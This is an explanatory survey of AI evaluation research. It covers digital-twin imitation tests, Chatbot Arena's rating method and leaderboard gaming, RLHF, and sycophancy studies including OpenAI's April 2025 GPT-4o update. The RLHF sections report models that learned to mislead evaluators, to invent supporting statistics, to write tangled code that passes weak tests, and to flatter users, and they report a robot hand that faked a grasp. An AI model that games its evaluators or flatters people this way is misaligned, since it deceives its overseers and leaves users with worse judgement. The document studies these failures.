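A model can match the spread of answers in a population without predicting who gave which answer. That matters for digital twins, which are models meant to stand in for particular people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes two large tests of them. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, gave an LLM each person's transcript, and compared its answers with that person's own on surveys, personality questionnaires and economic games. Peng and colleagues used twins built from each participant's answers to more than 500 survey questions, and tested them in 19 preregistered studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was only about 0.20. The twins did only modestly better than an LLM given no information about the individual.

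A correlation of 0.20 is low. If you pick two participants at random and use their twins to guess which of them scored higher on some question, you will be right about 56 per cent of the time, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve. People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect twin would fall short of a correlation of 1, but this inconsistency is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

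Digital twins can easily get the average right while getting individuals wrong. If 60 out of 100 people would accept a job abroad, and 60 of their twins, chosen at random, accept while the rest refuse, a survey of the twins gives exactly the right result. Yet on average only 52 twins would give the same answer as the person they model (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

Now suppose that every twin accepts. Sixty twins are right, up from 52, but the survey result is badly wrong, and the twins' answers still don't show who would refuse. So a high rate of agreement with individuals can also be misleading, especially on questions that most people answer the same way. A correlation avoids this problem because it measures whether the twins' answers vary with those of the people they represent. The interview study and the 19 later ones gave their twins different information and scored them differently,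 so we can't tell from this comparison whether a long interview makes a better twin than a long questionnaire.

### Fooling somebody's friends

Surveys leave out much of what makes a person recognisable. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore designed the Personal Imitation Game, a Turing test about a particular person. An interrogator chats with two players, a friend and an impostor pretending to be that friend, and has to work out which is which. Each round lasts up to ten minutes and has a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

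They first tested only people, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is not reliably better than guessing. Those who got it wrong were still 72 per cent confident on average.

For the machine version, the lead author built a system to impersonate himself. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a personality test, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years. Before each reply, the system looked up the 50 passages most similar to the current conversation. The interrogators were 20 friends and colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years, and nobody told them a machine might be playing.

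When the system played against one of the author's friends, both pretending to be the author, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author, they chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The author's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent, so interrogators might choose the system slightly more often than him, or they might usually identify him correctly. If the true rate were 65 per cent, it would take about 85 rounds to show reliably that interrogators weren't guessing. The author was also holding two conversations at once during his 20 rounds, which may have made him respond less like he normally would.

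Another problem with the design is that friends in the first study couldn't reliably tell each other from human impostors, even though the impostors had no archive to consult. The rules discouraged personal questions, and a topic such as an elephant on a roof gives people few chances to reveal who they are. A machine that does well under these conditions may have benefited from the same lack of evidence. The San Diego researchers included ELIZA to check that their judges could catch a poor imitation, and a similar check would help here.

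The interviews after the games are more informative than the scores. Several interrogators noticed that the system overdid the author's habits or used them at the wrong moment. It used too many emojis, opened with "Yo bruh" three times, and wrote "let's gooooo" at the wrong point in a conversation. One friend called the author incompetent and became suspicious when he didn't argue back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party.

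### Friends and strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew a volunteer with judges who didn't. It too used about ten years of one person's private messages, in this case the volunteer's, to build five imitators from Qwen2.5-7B, a small LLM. Some imitators were fine-tuned on the messages, some looked up relevant messages before replying, and some did both. The judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the imitations, and ranked all the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

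Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and they ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. The other five were strangers who had read only a basic profile, and they significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answer.

In one example, the volunteer was asked whether they were more drawn to big cities or to the slower life of smaller ones. They chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The imitation that did well with strangers also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A friend may know that the volunteer has never wanted that, but a stranger has no reason to doubt it. The strangers could judge only whether an answer suited somebody with that profile, much as judges in an ordinary Turing test judge whether a reply suits their idea of a person.

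Fine-tuning mostly helped the imitators copy the volunteer's style in everyday chat, and looking up old messages mostly helped them get opinions right. Combining the two gave the best results with friends. The study involved one volunteer, twelve judges and a model that was small even for its time, so better imitators may already exist. But tests of them should use judges who know the person, because strangers can't notice most of the mistakes that matter.

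### What the models can be used for

Centaur is good at predicting a person's next choice when it has their real earlier choices, and Binz and colleagues show that this can help find where a theory is wrong. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, another LLM suggested a simple rule: people pick the product with more positive ratings, and in a tie they follow the best expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once. The new rule fitted people's actual choices as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur it was simple enough to understand.

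Binz and colleagues also suggest trying experiments on Centaur before recruiting anyone, to find the design with the largest effect or work out how many participants are needed. This is much riskier because it depends on Centaur's free-running behaviour. Researchers who planned a horizon experiment this way might conclude that the effect doesn't exist. A trial run on Centaur would also be a poor way to check whether the instructions make sense, given how well it can predict choices without them. Its training data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, as its creators acknowledge, so there is even less reason to trust it about anyone else.

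Twins could help estimate what a group thinks if somebody first checks them against a similar group's real answers to similar questions. A check on one topic may not carry over to another, and the twins need to match the spread of opinion as well as the average. At a correlation of 0.20, they are no substitute for asking a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues propose that a twin might draft somebody's emails, which seems reasonable if that person reads the drafts before they go out, but letting the twin accept a job on that person's behalf would be reckless.

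## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by which answer people prefer

Someone who asks an LLM to draft an email usually wants a good draft and doesn't care whether it reads as if a friend wrote it. The best-known attempt to measure how well LLMs satisfy users is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by votes on their answers. A research organisation called LMSYS ran the site before it became a company, first named LMArena and later Arena. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes.

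Chatbot Arena collects preference votes, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks the better answer, declares a tie or votes that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect the result.

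### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating players' strength from contests between pairs of them. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If A has 1500 points and B has 1400, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

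The operators' software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared this way even if they have never been matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it about 76 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

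The gaps at the top are small. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1501. A 26-point lead means that the top model would win about 54 per cent of votes between the two. If you compared them on ten questions and voted like the average visitor, there would be a nearly 30 per cent chance that you preferred the tenth-placed model more often.

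A rating also depends on what people ask. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of votes on coding questions and 45 per cent on everything else. If a third of the questions are about coding, the two models tie. If half are, A leads by about 17 rating points, although neither model has changed. The mix of questions does shift. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators began counting votes from a new source in May 2026, and those votes more often involve coding and harder prompts.

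### Llama 4's two rankings

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta hadn't released the experimental version. When the leaderboard's operators added the released version, it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

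Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement of 8 April, which said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, as they call comparisons between two models, and said they were changing their policies. A Meta spokesperson called the model a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with, and said that it also did well on the leaderboard. One commenter on the newsletter thezvi listed steps for winning on the leaderboard, starting with praising the user.

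The released version performed fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research organisation was tracking at the time, on an index that combines benchmark results. The two lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable. Second and 32nd are a more useful comparison, because both versions came from the same company in the same month. Optimising for conversation seems to have raised the model's ranking by about thirty places, though outsiders don't know exactly how the versions differed.

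### Picking the best of many variants

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had been testing far more than one unreleased version. They sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, or 43 including the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10. A company didn't have to publish the scores of variants it decided not to release, so it could test many and announce only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team disclosed this, and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

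Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Every rating has some random error, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating in November had a margin of ±10 points after 4,255 votes, which implies a typical error (the standard error) of about 5 points. Now suppose a company submits N identical variants, each with an error of that size. Some will score too high and others too low, and the company publishes the one that was luckiest. On average its score exceeds the true rating by

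5 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27.

| Identical variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

Ten more points would hardly affect how often people preferred the model. Against an equally rated opponent, it would win 51.4 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. But in the November ranking, ten points would have lifted a model from joint eighth place to joint third.

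Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation, though their paper is inconsistent, giving about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table. It added that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. This is correct, but it happens slowly. If the lucky early votes still count, half the inflation remains when the model has received as many new votes as old ones.

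The two sides are partly talking about different things. Real variants aren't identical, so suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of 27 would then score about 32 points above the average variant, but only about 3 of those points would be luck. The rest would reflect voters' real preference for that variant and would remain after new votes. Arena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped a company find its best model. It is a benefit if voters prefer that variant for good reasons, but if they prefer it because it flatters them, the company has selected for flattery.

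Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are consistent. With margins of about 20 points, a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but this also means a company could easily gain a few places by luck.

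Arena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test variants privately. Arena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every company could test several variants, so the earlier wording was presumably less clear.

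Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. To test the value of this data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 per cent correlation between the test and the leaderboard, but this might not hold for a model trained specifically to answer this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that a company could use the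 data to improve its ArenaHard score, but weaker evidence that it could win more human votes in the same way.

### What voters reward besides correctness

In August 2024 the operators investigated why some small models ranked above models that most people considered better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding longer answers and heavier formatting. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that a vote could depend on these features as well as on the two models' strength. For length, they used

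z = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other has 500, z is 0.02. If they have 40 and 20, z is 0.33, although the difference is again 20 tokens. The researchers made similar comparisons for headings, bold text and lists. The software then estimates how much each feature affects people's votes, together with the models' ratings.

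For example, suppose a z of 1 is estimated to be worth 80 points. An answer twice as long as the other answer has a z of 0.33, which is worth about 27 points, enough to win 54 per cent of votes. If a model always writes twice as much as its rival and wins exactly 54 per cent of the time, its whole advantage comes from length, and style control gives the two models equal ratings.

Length mattered much more than formatting. After both adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

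Style control can correct too much, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's answers are both longer and better because it explains its reasoning, the adjustment could remove credit the model deserves. Style control can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for the features it measures, which do not include flattery or a confident tone.

Accuracy is harder to separate from style, since people often ask questions they can't answer themselves. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that checks facts directly. Software splits answers into individual claims, drops those that can't be settled online, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. In each battle, the answer with the higher average probability wins. An answer that makes no claims can't lose, and it beats one whose claims are mostly false, so confident mistakes hurt a model's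 ranking.

The agents checked over two million claims. In ordinary chat, models made an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87 per cent of all the claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Preference correlated only weakly with factual accuracy, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the operators gave more weight to accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily.

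This is the best recent evidence that preference votes miss something important, but it has limits. The agents that check the facts are AI systems too and can be wrong. Averaging also favours cautious answers, so an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores lower than one that makes a single true claim. The weak correlation is between models' overall scores, so it doesn't show how often voters picked the less accurate of the two answers they saw, or whether they could have known it was less accurate.

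### Voters became harder to please

Chen and colleagues asked whether voters' standards stay the same over time. They analysed about 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of model versions that their makers never updated. Across the sample, 17.1 per cent of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

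The models hadn't changed, so the cause had to be the voters, their questions or the website. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for prompt language, prompt difficulty and changes to the site. It also appeared among people who voted over a long period, although the researchers could identify people only by network address, which several people can share. People who started voting in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023, probably because they had grown used to better AI elsewhere.

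Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change measurably. This supports the leaderboard's basic method, which relies on comparisons. But a complaint that a model has got worse may reflect people's higher standards, and companies that train models on verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" should be careful about mixing old verdicts with new ones.

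Comparisons have a drawback too, because they can show that models have improved but not whether the best one is good enough for a particular job. By August 2024, the average model on the site would have been expected to score 78 per cent against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad in about a fifth of all battles in both months.

### The case for counting votes

A benchmark with fixed questions becomes less useful once those questions appear in training data. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which are unlike those people ask in real life. Visitors to Arena bring new questions every day, including some that researchers would not have thought of. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the questions were diverse enough to distinguish between models, and that ordinary voters agreed well with expert raters.

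Preference is also worth measuring in itself. A request for a wedding speech has no correct answer, and the person giving the speech is a reasonable judge of which draft is better. Even for factual questions, an answer that nobody can follow is of little use. Arena says that rewarding style is not a mistake, but that it worries about style that hides errors. Replacing people with software wouldn't remove bias either. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than people do.

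*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not performance on long tasks with real consequences. "Persuasive" seems too strong, because a voter who tests a piece of code or already knows the answer isn't just being persuaded. The point about long tasks is more convincing, because someone comparing two plans for a month's work can't wait a month to see which succeeds before voting.

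### What the leaderboard does now

Arena now discards votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Since September 2025, it has labelled an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also ranks models separately on the 5.5 per cent of prompts that it considers most expert. In the votes it added in May 2026, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now adjusts for both effects.

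The text ranking controls for style by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, but visitors have to switch on the factual adjustment, which gives accuracy a preset weight of 25 per cent. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic ratings for new models that don't yet have enough human votes.

Arena now sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with when it announced $150 million of new funding. Its first paid product came out after Singh and colleagues' study, so their complaints about favouritism aren't evidence that customers get better rankings. But these sales are a good reason for the operators to keep publishing their data and methods.

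Arena's largest change has been to rely less on votes in some of its newer rankings. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a command line. It records what happens during the work, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. In October the operators added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

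These records can also mislead. Agent Arena's steerability score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to score, and a model that made none earned nothing. In September 2026, the operators changed the score to cover every reply they can judge, including those that needed no correction.

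## Models trained on human approval: when the judge becomes the target

Companies also use preference votes, like those that rank models on Chatbot Arena, to train models. They adjust a model to give answers people prefer, so any mistake that evaluators tend to make can affect what the model learns.

### Learning from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, and a backflip is a good example. The training repeats three steps:

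1. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
2. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each clip.
3. The robot practises by trial and error, and the training makes movements that score well more common.

*B-Pref* (2021) describes how the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its scores into predictions. These scores are on a different scale from Arena's ratings. If two clips have total scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first score and raises the second. For an LLM, two answers to the same prompt replace the clips.

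The reward model saves a lot of human work. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned its backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip.

### The robot hand

In the same announcement, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't judge depth well from the picture, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a guide, which fixed the problem.

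The robot didn't need to know what a camera or an evaluator was. Positions that looked like a grasp scored well, so training made them more common. The problem was easy to fix once somebody noticed it, but a subtle error in a long answer is harder to notice.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Suppose an LLM answers half of all questions correctly, and evaluators approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Their overall approval is

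0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Approval rises to 0.70 if the model becomes right 60 per cent of the time. It also rises to 0.70 if the model is still right only half the time but evaluators approve 50 per cent of its wrong answers. A reward based on approval is the same in both cases, so training may produce whichever change is easier to learn. On a hard question, arguing more convincingly may well be easier to learn than finding the right answer.

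### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compares each of two small LLMs before and after RLHF, one on reading questions and the other on programming.

For the reading questions, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three minutes is only enough to read about a fifth of that at an ordinary speed.

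For programming, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote solutions to difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers, because three to five people had worked out the answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. The table shows the results of training with three different rewards. In it, false approval is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

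| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

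False approval therefore rose by about 24 points on reading questions and 18 on programming, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. This may be partly because the scoring counted unsure evaluators as rejecting the answer.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases. The students evaluating programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

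Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument about academic publishing, it made up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. They usually tried only a few simple ones, and wrong programs could still pass them all. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the one written before, but only the earlier program's mistake was easy to find.

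### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The LLM therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

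They then repeated the Arena-vote version with the newer Llama 3.1, the whole passage and some other changes, including a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that some widely used training software shortens text in this way. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators often don't have time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but their original paper claimed to show what happens under standard training, and readers couldn't have learned about these conditions from it.

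The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so although they got higher accuracy, we don't know whether people would have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged tangled code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

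The original human results still show that when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can produce answers that also mislead people. We don't know how often companies train their models with such rewards.

### What later studies found

Later studies have found that RLHF can make answers both more popular and more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that got the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to over 80 per cent. But the answers also contained more unsupported claims, more empty rhetoric and more true statements that gave a false impression. On political questions, these and similar faults increased by 4 to 10 per cent.

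Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when a bias in preference data carries over into the trained model's behaviour.

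Newer models aren't always more sycophantic, though. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share a base model but differ in their later training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the newer version was sycophantic about a tenth as often. In another pair of models, training on preferences made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. Whether training increases or reduces sycophancy seems to depend on which answers it rewards, so a company that looks for sycophancy can reduce it.

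### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

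OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment and published no figures.

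Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI normally includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in these comparisons, and it had just trained the model to get better votes. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

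OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave, were less happy, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over their impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the experts.

So careful human judgement was right here when the aggregated approval of users was wrong. An expert who talks to a model for hours can notice that it agrees with everything, but a user who rates one pleasant answer has little reason to suspect this. OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison quotes, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

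The experts were worried about tone and style, however, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. We also know about their doubts because this release went badly. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and a company that blocked a release whenever testers felt uneasy might never release anything. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to be willing to block one over testers' concerns, even when the numbers look good.

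### How people rate flattering answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people prefer flattery and how it affects them. They first tested 11 LLMs on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

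The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them.

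Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the discussions of real conflicts, people who talked to the flattering AI felt 25 per cent more in the right than the other participants, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined the dispute. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received critical answers, 75 per cent of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent among those who had received flattering ones.

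Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair. Telling them that a person had written the reply made them rate it more highly, but it didn't change how much the flattery affected their judgement.

The experiments in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had no neutral version for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live discussions, one version was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what the user had done. Some people who disliked the critical version may have been right to, since it would have criticised them even if they had behaved well. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where people also rated the flattering answer higher, even though the critical one agreed with the forum's verdict.

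The preference was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live discussions. But a small preference shared by thousands of people shows up clearly in the averages, and training can repeatedly favour the answers that score slightly higher.

### Three possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for being correct instead of for persuading people that it is. When Wen and colleagues trained models against known correct answers, the models became more accurate, and people mistook their remaining wrong answers for correct ones far less often. However, a model can also learn to exploit a weak check. The programming reward in the same study tested only whether a program ran correctly on two easy cases, and after training on it, people still approved incorrect programs more often.

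Suppose a program fails on 10 per cent of possible inputs. It has an 81 per cent chance of passing two randomly chosen tests, but less than a 3 per cent chance of passing 34. More tests catch many more faulty programs, but a developer has to write them, and training can favour programs that fail only on cases nobody thought to test. Some requests, such as advice about a quarrel with your sister, may have no correct answer to check against.

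Evaluators could instead have more time and better tools. The people who settled the reading questions had no time limit, and Wen and colleagues used their answers as the standard for judging everyone else's. This is too expensive for the huge number of answers used in training, which is why companies use a reward model. Extra time also helps only if people use it to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators skimmed answers for familiar words and mentally repaired contradictions in fluent text, much as readers did with GPT-2's unicorn story. Tools have a similar weakness, since the students who judged programs could run any test but mostly tried simple ones.

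The third remedy is to have other models help the evaluator, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested these methods on errors that mislead people, which are the errors evaluators most need help with.

The researchers also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of wrong answers. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly. The researchers' probe did little better than chance on the programs the model wrote after RLHF, so success on planted faults is poor evidence that a method will find faults that arise by accident.

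Assistants can also share the weaknesses of the people they help. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested models that look for errors in medical answers and found that they caught fewer errors in longer answers. The relationship was weak, and length explained less than half of the difference between the models that wrote the answers. But a company that used such a checker as a reward could end up training its model to write longer answers, which Arena's voters already tend to prefer.

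## Software developers: felt speed, measured speed and code that reviewers reject

People often say how much time AI saves them at work, which is harder to judge than whether an answer is good. Programmers have more experience to go on than most, but few time their work both with and without AI. In 2025 the research organisation METR timed a group of experienced developers, who thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

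### A trial with 16 developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who or what gets a treatment. The researchers recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years.

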